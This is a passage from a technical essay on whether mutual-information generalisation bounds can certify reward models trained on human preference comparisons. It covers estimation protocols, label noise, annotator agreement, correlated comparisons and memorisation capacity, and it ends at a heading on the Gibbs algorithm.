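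Repeated runs can't supply an upper limit either, unless the developer assumes something about the training procedure. Suppose that a procedure usually returns fixed weights but copies the whole training set into them once in every 1,000 runs. At 100 bits per comparison, I(S;W) is about 3,500 nats, but a developer who tried 100 runs would have a 90 per cent chance of seeing only the fixed weights.

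McAllester and Stratos suggest a more practical estimator. Mutual information is the difference between two entropies, and they estimate each entropy with an upper bound. This works better when the mutual information is large, but the difference between two upper bounds is neither an upper nor a lower bound on it. A developer can instead limit the information by design, with noise or compression, or measure the information in something much smaller than the weights.

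### The supersample and four kinds of information

Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, introduced CMI by replacing the question of how much of the training set an observer could reconstruct with the question of how much the observer could recognise. The 2n comparisons, arranged in n slots of two, form the supersample, Z̃. The observer knows all of them and tries to work out from the weights which one in each slot the coin flip Uᵢ picked for training. The information that the weights provide is

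CMI = I(W;U|Z̃).

Each slot contains one hidden bit, however long the prompts and responses are, so a reward model that reveals k of its training comparisons and nothing about the rest has a CMI of k bits. With 50,000 slots, the basic CMI bound limits the expected gap to 5 percentage points only if CMI is at most 62.5 nats, which is equivalent to revealing about 90 of the 50,000 coin flips.

An ordinary training procedure will exceed this. If training is deterministic, an observer with unlimited computing power could train on every possible selection and see which one produces the weights W. The observer would nearly always recover every coin flip, and the bound would be vacuous.

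*Information-theoretic generalization bounds for black-box learning algorithms* (Harutyunyan, Raginsky and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by letting the observer see only the model's predictions, not its weights. This excludes information that has no effect on the model's behaviour. For example, a training procedure could write its training set into digits of the weights that are too small to change any prediction. Every weight-based bound would then become vacuous, although the model would generalise as well as before. The paper also shows that the bound is tightest, and easiest to compute, when the observer looks at one slot at a time.

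Later work gives the observer even less information. In evaluated CMI, which Steinke and Zakynthinou proposed and *A New Family of Generalization Bounds Using Samplewise Evaluated CMI* (2022) developed, the observer sees the two losses in a slot. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds from Supersamples* (Wang and Mao, 2023) reduced these to one number, the loss on the second comparison minus the loss on the first. In the table, Fᵢ is the pair of predictions in slot i, Lᵢ is the pair of losses and ΔLᵢ is the difference between the losses.

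| Quantity | What the observer sees | Information | Limit on the expected gap, for a loss between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMI | All the weights | I(W;U∣Z̃) | √(2 × CMI / n) |
| f-CMI | The two predictions in a slot | I(Fᵢ;Uᵢ∣Z̃) | Average over slots of √(2 I(Fᵢ;Uᵢ∣Z̃)) |
| Evaluated CMI | The two losses in a slot | I(Lᵢ;Uᵢ∣Z̃) | Average over slots of √(2 I(Lᵢ;Uᵢ∣Z̃)) |
| ld-CMI | The difference between the two losses | I(ΔLᵢ;Uᵢ∣Z̃) | Average over slots of √(2 I(ΔLᵢ;Uᵢ∣Z̃)) |

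The weights determine the predictions, which determine the losses, which determine the difference between the losses. By the data-processing inequality, the information about a coin flip cannot increase at any of these steps. For the log loss with margins clipped at B, each bound must be multiplied by B, the length of the loss's range.

For a reward model, going from predictions to losses may remove no information. The observer knows which response the annotator preferred, so the margin and the log loss determine each other. The same holds for the 0–1 loss if the prediction is only which response scored higher. Taking the difference between two losses does remove information. With the 0–1 loss, an observer who sees a difference of zero cannot tell whether the model ranked both comparisons correctly or both wrongly.

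Wang and Mao also proved a version for an observer who does not see the comparisons at all:

|G| ≤ (1/n) Σ √(2 I(ΔLᵢ;Uᵢ)).

Removing the supersample from the observer's knowledge can only lower the information further.

All these quantities measure how well an observer could perform a membership test, which tries to tell whether a model was trained on a given example. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) show in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* that the information a loss carries about membership equals a weighted Jensen–Shannon divergence (a measure of the difference between two distributions) between the distributions of losses on training and unseen examples. If the two distributions are identical, the test does no better than chance.

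### A protocol for a reward model

To estimate f-CMI or ld-CMI for a reward model, a developer could adapt the procedure that Harutyunyan and colleagues used for image classifiers:

1. Collect 2n labelled comparisons and arrange them at random in n slots of two.
2. Toss a coin for each slot and train a reward model on the n comparisons that the coins pick.
3. Record the model's margin on all 2n comparisons.
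4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 another K − 1 times, with the same slots but new coin flips and a new random seed.
5. For each slot, count how often each loss difference occurred with each result of the coin. Treat these frequencies as probabilities, calculate I(ΔLᵢ;Uᵢ) for that slot and average √(2 I(ΔLᵢ;Uᵢ)) over all the slots.

The developer must record margins on both comparisons in a slot, because predictions on unseen data alone can reveal nothing about the coins even when the generalisation gap is large. Harutyunyan and colleagues give the example of a learner that memorises its training data and makes the same prediction for everything else.

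With n = 50,000, the protocol needs 100,000 labelled comparisons, twice as many as training alone. Annotators have to label them all because, over 40 runs, the coin flips will select practically every comparison for training at least once. For a single run, f-CMI would not require labels for the unseen comparisons. A developer with a fixed budget of 50,000 comparisons would have to train on 25,000, and the bound would apply to reward models trained on that many, not to one later retrained on the full set.

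The protocol also requires training the model K times for each supersample. Harutyunyan and colleagues used 40 training runs for their largest experiment, all on one supersample, and 150 for a smaller one, with 30 selections from each of five supersamples. One supersample is not strictly enough, because the bound is an average over all the supersamples the source might have produced.

Forty runs give a poor estimate of the information in any one slot. The frequencies will differ slightly between heads and tails by chance, and the calculation counts these differences as information. Harutyunyan and colleagues put the resulting bias at order 1/K for K runs. The bias is upward, which is the safe direction for a certificate, but the square root can make its effect on the bound large. If a slot's loss difference carries no information but takes each of its three values (−1, 0 and 1) reasonably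 often, the estimate of √(2I) will average about 1.25/√K by the usual large-sample approximation. With 40 runs this is 0.20, so the bound could be 20 percentage points for a reward model with no gap. Getting the error below one point would take about 16,000 runs. Slots where every run gives the same loss difference add no error, so the actual figure will be lower for a model whose rankings rarely change from run to run.

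Other designs need fewer extra labels. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* gives a bound for n training comparisons chosen at random from a larger set of N. If ρ is the share chosen, the expected gap is at most √(I / (2ρ(1 − ρ))), where I is the average information that the loss on one comparison carries about whether that comparison was chosen. With 50,000 comparisons for training and 5,000 unseen, the bound guarantees an expected gap of at most 5 points if I is no more than 0.0004 nats, compared with 0.00125 nats when the two sets are the same size. The developer would save 45,000 labels but would have to estimate a smaller quantity.

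The extreme case is to leave out a single comparison. *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors* points out that this leaves only n + 1 possible selections instead of 2ⁿ. But the limit is then roughly √(I/2), with no division by n, where I is the information the weights carry about which comparison is missing. A 5-point limit requires I to be at most 0.005 nats. If the weights identify the missing comparison, I is ln 50,001, or 10.8 nats, and the limit is about 230 points.

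Perfect estimates for every slot would still limit only the average gap, as the counterexample with even and odd groups shows. Bounding the total information about all the coins (CMI) does give a guarantee for a single run. Steinke and Zakynthinou proved that the probability of a gap of α or more is at most (3 × CMI + 2)/(α²n). With n = 50,000, guaranteeing a gap below 5 points with 95 per cent confidence therefore requires a CMI of at most 1.4 nats, about the information in two coin flips.

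A similar result in *A New Family of Generalization Bounds Using Samplewise Evaluated CMI* uses the full list of losses instead of the weights, but its constants are larger. Even if the losses revealed nothing about the coins, it would support a 5-point limit with only about 93 per cent confidence at this sample size. The list also has 100,000 entries, so estimating what it reveals about 50,000 coins again runs into the problem that McAllester and Stratos identified.

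### Experiments on image classifiers

Harutyunyan and colleagues tested f-CMI on networks that were realistic in 2021. They took ResNet-50, an image classifier already trained on the large ImageNet collection, and fine-tuned it on up to 20,000 images from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. With 20,000 images, the generalisation gap was 5 per cent and the f-CMI bound was 16 per cent. The bound was about three times the gap at all three sample sizes they tried.

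A factor of three could be tolerable for a reward model with a small gap. With a training risk of 0.28, a bound of 16 points would limit the expected population risk to 0.44, which is better than guessing. With a gap of 8 points, a bound three times as large would raise the limit to 0.52, which no longer guarantees that the model beats guessing. It is also unclear whether the factor would stay at three. CIFAR-10 images have clear labels and the fine-tuned network classified most of them correctly, whereas reward models misrank many comparisons even in their training data.

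Another experiment used a network with about 200,000 weights, trained to tell handwritten fours from nines. The bound was not vacuous even with 75 training images. Widening the network to about three million weights made little difference, which is encouraging because a bound based on counting weights would have become much worse.

Comparing f-CMI with a weight-based bound required the information in the weights to be finite. The experiment therefore used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to the weights at every training step, and compared f-CMI with a bound that Negrea and colleagues had designed for SGLD. After one epoch of fine-tuning ResNet-50 on 20,000 images, the weight-based bound was about 0.45, the f-CMI bound about 0.1 and the generalisation gap about 0.02.

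On the handwritten digits, the SGLD bound was tighter than the prediction-based bound for the first 12 epochs. f-CMI was also large early in training, even though the generalisation gap was extremely small. Harutyunyan and colleagues connect this to earlier findings that membership tests can succeed against models that generalise well.

Wang and Mao repeated the main experiments with loss differences and obtained tighter bounds. Their test most relevant to preference data used artificial data with ten overlapping classes, so the classifier made many errors even on its training data. One of the best earlier bounds was vacuous at every sample size. Of the bounds they compared, only the version that did not condition on the supersample was never vacuous. They averaged 5,000 training runs for each sample size, which was feasible because the classifier was linear.

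### Accurate models whose losses reveal the coins

Even a perfect estimate of ld-CMI may not give a useful bound. *An Accuracy–Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information* (Yueksel, 2026) proves that in some simple problems every accurate learner must reveal a constant fraction of a bit per slot on some distribution, even though its generalisation gap tends to zero as n grows.

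The theorem concerns linear models. Each training example is a vector z of d numbers, each equal to 1/√d or −1/√d. The signs are independent, and each has its own unknown bias. The learner chooses a weight vector θ with length at most 1. Its loss is φ(⟨θ,z⟩) plus a penalty on large weights, where ⟨θ,z⟩ is the inner product. The function φ must be smooth and convex, with a non-zero slope at zero. For example, φ(t) = ln(1 + e^(−t)) with the penalty ½‖θ‖² gives ridge-regularised logistic regression.

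A learner is ε-accurate if, for every choice of biases, its expected population risk is within ε of the best possible. Suppose that d is at least 32n and that n is close to the smallest sample size that allows this accuracy, which is of order 1/ε with the ridge penalty. Yueksel proved that for every ε-accurate learner, some choice of biases makes the total ld-CMI at least a constant times n. For those biases, the average of √(2 I(ΔLᵢ;Uᵢ|Z̃)) stays above a fixed positive number however large n is. But the expected gap is at most 4L/√n, where L is the steepest slope of φ on the range of possible margins. For the logistic loss and n = 50,000, this bound is 0.013.

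The reason is easiest to see with φ(t) = −t and the ridge penalty, where the best fit to the training data is the average of the training examples. The inner product of this average with a training example includes the product of that example with itself, which contributes 1/n. An unseen example has no such term. Chance overlaps between different examples add noise of order 1/√(nd), which is much smaller than 1/n when d is much larger than n. The loss is therefore usually lower on the training example than on the unseen one, by about 1/n, and an observer can infer the coin flip from the sign of the difference. A difference of 1/3,000 hardly affects the generalisation gap, but it can still reveal most of a bit.

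In Yueksel's experiments, with d = 64n and n between 50 and 3,000, the loss differences revealed an estimated 0.888 to 0.915 bits per slot. For the learner that averages its examples, the generalisation gap fell almost exactly in proportion to 1/n, while the ld-CMI bound stayed above 2. The bound was between 128 and 6,290 times the gap, depending on n.

One remedy is to add noise to the loss differences when measuring them. If the noise is as large as the range of the losses, a difference of 1/n reveals very little, and the resulting bound has the same order as the gap. But Yueksel shows that a bound with no information term is at least as tight. The expected gap can't exceed the root-mean-square loss difference, which was only 12 to 13 per cent larger than the gap in the experiments.

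A linear Bradley–Terry model has exactly the logistic loss in the theorem. Suppose that a fixed network turns each response into a list of features, f(a) for the preferred response and f(b) for the rejected one, and that the reward is ⟨θ,f⟩. The margin is

⟨θ,f(a)⟩ − ⟨θ,f(b)⟩ = ⟨θ,z⟩, where z = f(a) − f(b),

so the log loss is ln(1 + e^(−⟨θ,z⟩)). With the ridge penalty, fitting the reward model is ridge-regularised logistic regression on feature differences. The two-sided bound also holds without a penalty, at sample sizes of order 1/ε². So the Bradley–Terry loss does nothing by itself to prevent the problem.

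Whether the problem arises in practice is less certain. The theorem is about the worst distribution in a family, and real feature differences are unlikely to be independent signs. The theorem requires accuracy across the whole family because a learner that always returned the best weights for one distribution would be accurate on that distribution, yet its output would reveal nothing about the training data. With 50,000 comparisons, the theorem also requires d to be at least 1.6 million, while the last layer of a reward model usually has a few thousand features. In the averaging example, the signal fades in proportion to d/n when d is much smaller than n. The reward models of Verhoeven and colleagues had nearly 400 adjustable weights per comparison, which would be enough, but the models were not linear.

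The small constants are another reason for caution. For ridge-regularised logistic regression, the theorem guarantees a minimum of only about 0.0001 bits per slot even in the limit of small ε, thousands of times less than in the experiments. So although the theorem shows that a bound of this type cannot tend to zero in these problems, it does not on its own show that the bound is vacuous at any given sample size.

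### What the unseen comparisons already show

Yueksel's theorem does not apply to the 0–1 ranking loss, which ignores tiny differences in margin unless they change a ranking. For this loss, the version of the bound without conditioning on the supersample has a simple formula. Let a be the probability that the model ranks the training comparison in a slot correctly and the unseen one wrongly, and let b be the probability of the reverse. When the two losses are equal, the observer learns nothing. Otherwise the observer's best guess is that the correctly ranked comparison was the one used in training, and this is right with probability a/(a + b), provided that a is larger than b. The information is therefore

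I(ΔLᵢ;Uᵢ) = (a + b) × (ln 2 − H),

where H is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability a/(a + b). The expected generalisation gap is a − b, because the cases where both rankings are wrong cancel out.

Suppose the training risk is 0.25, the population risk is 0.30 and errors on the two comparisons are independent. Then a is 0.225 and b is 0.175. The information is 0.0031 nats per slot, and the bound limits the gap between the two risks to 7.9 percentage points, which is good by the standards of the field. But the developer has to know a and b to calculate the bound, and subtracting b from a gives the true gap of 5 points.

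The developer also doesn't need the 40 runs here. If training shuffles the comparisons, the coin and the loss difference have the same joint distribution in every slot, so the developer can estimate a and b from all 50,000 slots of a single run. The developer can also compute the gap directly from that run by subtracting the error rate on the training comparisons from the error rate on the unseen comparisons.

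Tighter information bounds can help explain why a training procedure generalises, but estimating them by experiment still amounts to measuring held-out error in different units. Wang and Mao proved that when a model makes no training errors, the average information per slot divided by ln 2 exactly equals the population risk. In the formula above, b is then zero and a is the error rate on unseen comparisons, so the information is a ln 2. *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors* describes a later bound, based on losses converted to binary values, that also characterises the generalisation gap exactly.

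Steinke and Zakynthinou introduced the unseen half of the supersample as a device for proofs, and nobody has to collect those examples if theory alone can show that CMI is small. A developer who follows the protocol must collect and label them, and can then test the reward model on them. Harutyunyan and colleagues tested their models on unseen examples to measure the gaps they compared with their bounds. With 50,000 unseen comparisons, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95 per cent confidence that the population risk of the model actually trained is at most 0.55 percentage points above its error rate on those comparisons.

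## How few, noisy and correlated labels change the bound

The 250-nat allowance assumes 50,000 independent comparisons. Many preference datasets are smaller, their labels are noisy, and their comparisons often share a prompt or an annotator. A reward model must contain more information to fit noisy labels closely, and the bound allows less information when comparisons share prompts or annotators.

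### Information about texts and information about labels

Let X be the prompts and responses in the training set and Y the labels, which record the annotators' choices. The chain rule for mutual information splits the total into two parts:

I(W;S) = I(W;X) + I(W;Y|X).

I(W;X) measures how much information the weights contain about which prompts and responses the developer used. I(W;Y|X) measures how much information they contain about the labels, given all the texts. *Improving Generalization by Controlling Label-Noise Information in Neural Network Weights* (Harutyunyan et al., 2020) uses I(W;Y|X) to measure label memorisation.

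I(W;Y|X) measures memorisation rather than learning because the observer also knows the source, including how often annotators would choose each response. This observer learns nothing new from a reward model that has learned only that annotators prefer correct answers. If the texts determine every label, I(W;Y|X) is zero. If annotators reverse a random quarter of the labels, each label has an entropy of 0.811 bits (0.562 nats) given its text, and a model can memorise at most that much per comparison.

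This memorisation lowers the log loss. Harutyunyan and colleagues start from a formula in which the expected training loss equals the entropy of the labels minus the memorised information, plus a non-negative term. With a quarter of the labels reversed, the entropy is about 0.56 nats per comparison, so an average training loss of 0.40 nats implies that the model has memorised at least 0.16 nats per comparison.

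### A reward model that fits 95 per cent of noisy labels

Suppose that a reward model agrees with 95 per cent of its 50,000 training labels, a random 25 per cent of which are wrong. An observer who has the texts and the weights can run the model and recover all but 5 per cent of the labels. Correcting the rest takes a list of the model's errors, which needs at most 0.286 bits per comparison. Without the weights, the observer would need 0.811 bits. The weights must therefore supply at least 0.52 bits per comparison, or about 18,200 nats in total. For two-way labels, Harutyunyan and colleagues' general result is

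I(W;Y|X)/n ≥ H(p) − H(r),

where p is the probability of a wrong label and r is the expected training error.

Even if the weights contain no information about the texts, the Xu–Raginsky bound on the generalisation gap is at least √(0.364/2), or about 0.43. More data does not help if the model still fits 95 per cent of the labels, just as it does not help for a model that stores every label. Adding the training risk of 0.05 gives a bound of 0.48 on the population risk, barely below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

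The developer can detect the overfitting without any bound. No reward model can agree with more than 75 per cent of new labels from this source on average (the noise ceiling), so a training accuracy of 95 per cent implies a generalisation gap of at least 20 percentage points.

| Training accuracy | Least information about each label | Lowest possible Xu–Raginsky limit | Least gap implied by the noise ceiling |
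|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.09 bits | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| 85% | 0.20 bits | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.34 bits | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| 95% | 0.52 bits | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| 100% | 0.81 bits | 0.53 | 0.25 |

A perfect model that ignored the errors would score between 74.6 and 75.4 per cent on 95 per cent of training sets of this size, so even a score of 77 per cent would be suspicious. A model that stayed within the 250-nat allowance could not average more than about 75.5 per cent.

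A model can overfit even when its training accuracy is below the ceiling. One that memorised 40 per cent of the labels and guessed the rest would score 70 per cent in training and 50 per cent on new comparisons.

Harutyunyan and colleagues demonstrated the effect on handwritten digits with 80 per cent of the training labels wrong. A network that stored no information about the errors could match at most 20 per cent of the training labels on average. Ordinary training soon exceeded that level, even with dropout or weight decay, two standard defences against overfitting, and the network did poorly on clean validation data. The team then added a second network that predicted the training gradients without seeing the labels. Training accuracy now stayed near 20 per cent, and the classifier did well on clean data. *On information captured by neural networks* (2023) cites related evidence that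 a network's weights take more bits to describe after training on noisy labels.

### From noisy risk to clean risk

A developer wants to know how often the reward model disagrees with the correct label, but can count only disagreements with the recorded one. Let c be the clean risk, meaning the error rate against correct labels, and suppose that each new label is wrong with probability p, whatever the comparison. When the model is right, the recorded label counts against it with probability p. When the model is wrong, the label counts against it with probability 1 − p. So

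noisy risk = (1 − c)p + c(1 − p) = p + (1 − 2p)c.

At p = 0.25, the clean risk is twice the amount by which the noisy risk exceeds 0.25. If the noisy risk is between 0.35 and 0.40, the clean risk is between 0.20 and 0.30, so 5 points of uncertainty in the noisy risk become 10 in the clean risk. Estimating the clean risk to within 5 points therefore requires estimating the noisy risk to within 2.5, which cuts the allowed information from 250 nats to 62.5.

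The developer also needs to know p. With a noisy risk of 0.35, the clean risk is 0.25 if p is 0.20, but only 0.125 if p is 0.30. Overestimating the noise makes the reward model look better than it is, so a certificate for clean risk needs a reliable lower limit on p.

The formula applies only to new labels. The label errors in the training set have already influenced the weights, so they are not independent of the model's mistakes. A developer who applied the formula to a training risk of 0.05 would get a clean risk of −0.40, which is impossible.

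Systematic bias makes the formula wrong even on new labels. Suppose annotators choose a longer but worse response in a quarter of all comparisons and make no other errors. A reward model that learns this habit agrees with every label, so its noisy risk is zero, but its clean risk is 0.25. A model that always prefers the better response has a clean risk of zero but a noisy risk of 0.25, so it scores worse on the recorded labels.

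In general, if p varies from one comparison to another, the noisy risk is

p̄ + (1 − 2p̄)c − 2C,

where p̄ is the average of p and C is the covariance between p and the model's errors. C is positive when the model tends to go wrong on the same comparisons as the annotators. The simple formula then underestimates the clean risk. Reward models learn from annotators, so this is the likely direction.

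### What annotator agreement reveals about noise

Developers rarely have correct labels to check against, but they can ask two people to judge the same comparison. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports that the labellers who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time, and that a separate group did so 77.3 per cent of the time.

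Recent agreement rates are similar. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had at least three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports. Any two experts agreed on 71.4 per cent of pairs, though all held at least a master's degree. *TaP* (2025) reports human agreement of nearly 80 per cent on 300 samples, and gives a range of 60 to 75 per cent for comparison.

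People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 judgements after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response 68.0 per cent of the time. This rate was 73.9 per cent when they had first called one response much better and 58.6 per cent when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small. Participants could also answer "about the same", so the rate might be higher if they had to choose one response.

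The rate a at which two independent annotators agree gives only a range for the noise ceiling, which is the best possible accuracy on their labels. If every comparison is equally hard and each annotator picks the more common label with probability p, then a = p² + (1 − p)², and the ceiling is p = (1 + √(2a − 1))/2. If instead some comparisons are obvious and the rest are toss-ups, annotators disagree on half of the toss-ups, and the ceiling is only a. Any other mixture of difficulties gives a ceiling between these two values.

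| Annotators | Agreement | Noise ceiling for a single label |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT training labellers | 72.6% | 72.6% to 83.6% |
| InstructGPT separate group | 77.3% | 77.3% to 86.9% |
| Experts in the study by Lv and colleagues | 71.4% | 71.4% to 82.7% |
| *TaP* annotators | about 80% | 80% to 88.7% |

A developer can be sure that training accuracy shows overfitting only if it exceeds the top of the range. For a single expert's label in Lv and colleagues' data, 78 per cent accuracy could mean that the model has memorised noise or that it could still improve.

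Lv and colleagues trained on majority votes, which reduce label noise in only one of the two extreme cases. If every comparison is equally hard, a majority vote of three lowers the error rate from 17 to 8 per cent. If the disagreements come from toss-ups, a second panel would reverse half of the majority votes on those comparisons, so the noise stays at about 29 per cent.

Some published agreement rates are much higher because the developers calculated them after discarding disagreements. *HelpSteer2* (2024) measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 at the level expected by chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. Weighted kappa for helpfulness ratings rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the developers collected up to five annotations per sample, kept the three that agreed most and added human reviews.

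In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a weighted kappa of 0.890 for 40,476 comparisons. They too kept the three closest annotations, and they dropped samples where even those differed widely. If there were only two possible labels, this selection would make random labels appear to agree perfectly, since any five labels include three that match. The effect was less extreme on HelpSteer3's six-point scale, but its kappa still doesn't measure how well two new annotators would agree.

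Dropping difficult comparisons may well produce a better reward model, but it changes the population that a certificate describes. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* trained and tested its reward model on only the 291 pairs with strong preferences and reached 72.8 per cent accuracy, a figure that applies to pairs on which people have clear views. With 291 comparisons, the Xu–Raginsky bound also allows only 1.5 nats (about two bits) of mutual information for a 5-point gap.

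Annotators that often agree can still share a bias. In *TaP*, language models used as annotators agreed with one another more than 90 per cent of the time, but models trained on similar data may make the same errors. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) provides some evidence that such annotators can also be accurate. In that study, language models guided by human-verified examples matched the verified labels more often than unaided human annotators did.

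Annotators' habits can also depend on their employer. Wang and colleagues found that annotators from one vendor mostly gave clear verdicts, while those from another, who judged the multilingual data, more often said "slightly better". They suggest that the vendors' training might explain the difference, although the multilingual prompts may also have been easier.

### Comparisons that share a prompt or a person

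The Xu–Raginsky theorem requires n independent examples. To save time, the InstructGPT team asked labellers to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses gives K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, which is six for K = 4 and 36 for K = 9. The team's 33,000 training prompts could have yielded between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, but these were far from independent. If a labeller misses an error in one of nine responses, the oversight can affect all eight comparisons that include that response.

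The theorem still holds if the developer treats each prompt as one example and uses the average loss over its comparisons. That average also lies between 0 and 1, so σ is still at most 1/2, but n is now the number of prompts. For 50,000 comparisons from rankings of four, n is about 8,300 and the allowance for a 5-point gap falls from 250 nats to 42. For rankings of nine, n is about 1,400 and the allowance is 7 nats.

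This is a cautious count, because comparisons on the same prompt are not perfectly correlated. Survey statisticians often divide the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation within it. With 36 comparisons per prompt and a correlation of 0.1, 50,000 comparisons are equivalent to about 11,000 independent ones. This correction describes the variance of an average for a fixed model, so a developer cannot use the result directly as the sample size in the Xu–Raginsky theorem.

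The dependence also affected training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the reward model overfitted in a single pass when the team shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset. Each response then appeared in K − 1 separate updates, so one pass through the dataset amounted to several passes over the responses. The team solved this by putting all the comparisons from a prompt into the same update, which greatly improved validation accuracy and log loss. Lambert adds that averaging the loss within each prompt stops prompts with many responses from dominating. Neither step increases the number of independent prompts.

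Labels can also be correlated because the same people supply many of them. About 40 contractors supplied InstructGPT's demonstrations, comparisons and main evaluations. Their shared tastes are part of the data distribution if the bound is meant to cover new prompts judged by the same people. But if it is meant to cover the judgements of people in general, the number of independent units is closer to 40, and the mutual information can be at most 0.2 nats for the bound to guarantee a gap of no more than 5 percentage points.

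PRISM, one of the two collections that Verhoeven and colleagues used, shows how much depends on the choice of unit.

| Unit treated as independent in PRISM | Number | Information allowed for a 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 57,900 | 290 nats |
| Conversational turn | 27,200 | 136 nats |
| Conversation | 8,000 | 40 nats |
| User | 1,400 | 7 nats |

The users are not interchangeable either. On Community Alignment, Verhoeven and colleagues' reward models did much worse on unseen comparisons from people with at most a secondary education, nearly all of whom had joined in a second wave of recruitment. The experimenters put all of each user's comparisons in the same split, so that a model could not learn a person's tastes in training and benefit from them in testing. The InstructGPT team also split its data by user and accepted at most 200 prompts from each.

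Dependence between responses can nevertheless help a reward model learn. In *Reward Generalization in RLHF*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) generated responses as branches of a tree, so that many shared an opening and differed only later. They modelled responses as nodes in a network and comparisons as links, then measured the remaining uncertainty in the reward difference between two responses. In this model, the tree can reduce that uncertainty by a factor of order log n / log log n compared with independent responses. In experiments on three language tasks, the tree method won 65 per cent of contests against the alternatives on average. But their analysis fixes a single prompt, and the whole tree would count as only one example in a certificate about new prompts.

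### Why repeated passes cause overfitting

In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth and drew random labels from its Bradley–Terry probabilities. They then trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on those labels. The overfitting they found therefore did not come from biased annotators.

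One paper illustrates the problem with three responses whose true scores are 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare the first response with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. That single label favours the third response with probability 0.27. The log loss on this comparison keeps falling as the margin grows, so training to convergence pushes the margin towards infinity in favour of whichever response the label prefers. The paper proves that, for any sample size n above 500, there is a problem of this type where the trained model's population log loss exceeds the minimum by an arbitrarily large amount with probability at least 0.09.

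This failure would barely affect a bound on ranking errors, because the rare pair makes up about one comparison in 1,000 and its label contains less than one bit. Yet the third response gets the highest score in 27 per cent of cases, and a policy that always chooses the top-scoring response will then choose it.

The same example suggests why one epoch often works. After a single gradient step from equal scores, the difference between two responses' scores depends on how many more comparisons each has won than lost. A response's score can therefore hardly change if it has one comparison, but can change a lot if it has 1,000. With further training, even a single comparison can change the score a lot.

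After each epoch, Iterative Data Smoothing replaces every label with a weighted average of the old label and the model's current prediction. The scores for pairs with many comparisons settle before their labels change much, while the labels for rare pairs drift towards one half before the scores settle, which leaves the model little to memorise. Held-out loss under this method kept falling until training converged. Some of the benefit may have come from the experimenters restoring the best checkpoint, chosen with validation data, after each epoch.

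*Command A* describes a commercial recipe with similar elements. The developers trained the reward model for one epoch on about 4 million lower-quality comparisons relabelled by a group of reward models, then on about 350,000 higher-quality ones. Many labels in the second set were probabilities rather than binary choices, and confirmed ties were labelled 0.5.

Memorisation can make a model more confident without changing its rankings. Verhoeven and colleagues found that their models became much more confident about a training comparison when the user had strongly preferred one response. On unseen comparisons, the strength of the preference made little difference to the models' confidence. They conclude that the models memorise easy cases, where a larger margin lowers the training loss without improving predictions. This widens the generalisation gap in log loss but does not change the gap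 in 0–1 loss where the ranking was already right.

### Storage capacity and the size of the data

Reward models have ample room to memorise their labels. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured storage by training language models on random sequences. These contain no pattern to learn, so a model can get better at compressing them only by memorising them. As the datasets grew, the amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits.

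Capacity varies with the model's design and training. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar method with random labels on another family of transformers and found about 0.78 bits per parameter. Reward models often train only an adapter, a small set of new weights added to a frozen network. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) measured 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter for LoRA, the most common kind of adapter. Adapters in the network's feed-forward layers stored about 1.5 times as much as same-sized adapters in its attention layers.

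A two-way label contains at most one bit, so the labels on 50,000 comparisons contain at most 50,000 bits. Storing them all would take about 14,000 parameters at 3.6 bits per parameter, or about 64,000 at 0.78. At the rates Tan and colleagues measured, the 22.5 million adapter weights in Verhoeven and colleagues' reward models could hold 45 to 77 million bits, roughly 800 to 1,300 times as many as PRISM's labels contain.

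The texts contain much more information than the labels. A comparison in HelpSteer3 averages about 6,000 characters, counting the conversation and both responses. At roughly one bit per character, 50,000 such comparisons contain 300 million bits, several times what the adapter could hold. But memorising the exact wording of a response doesn't directly lower the loss, whereas memorising any label does.

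Morris and colleagues found that language models trained on ordinary text memorise it until their capacity is full, and then rely increasingly on general patterns. A reward model's labels come nowhere near filling its capacity, so limited capacity will not stop it from memorising them. But capacity is only an upper limit, and the training method affects how much of it a model uses. In an experiment on three-digit addition, Tan and colleagues found that an adapter trained with supervision stored about three times as much information specific to its examples as one trained with reinforcement learning to the same accuracy. Reward models are also trained with supervision.

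A developer could try to enforce the 250-nat (361-bit) allowance by making the adapter very small. At the measured rates, it could have between 106 and 180 weights. An adapter of that size might still exceed the allowance, because the rates measure how much information training stored, not how much the weights could hold. If each weight takes up 16 bits, an adapter is guaranteed to stay within the allowance only if it has at most 22 weights.

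## Limiting the information by noise or compression

An adapter with 22 sixteen-bit weights is small enough to keep I(S;W) within the 250-nat allowance whatever the training data, so a developer who uses one does not need to estimate I(S;W).

Xu and Raginsky suggest limiting the information either before training, by adding noise to the data or deleting some of it, or afterwards, by adding noise to the weights or rounding them. Both methods rely on the data-processing inequality. For example, if a developer trains weights W̃ and then adds noise to them or rounds them to get W, I(S;W) cannot exceed I(W̃;W).

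### The Gibbs algorithm

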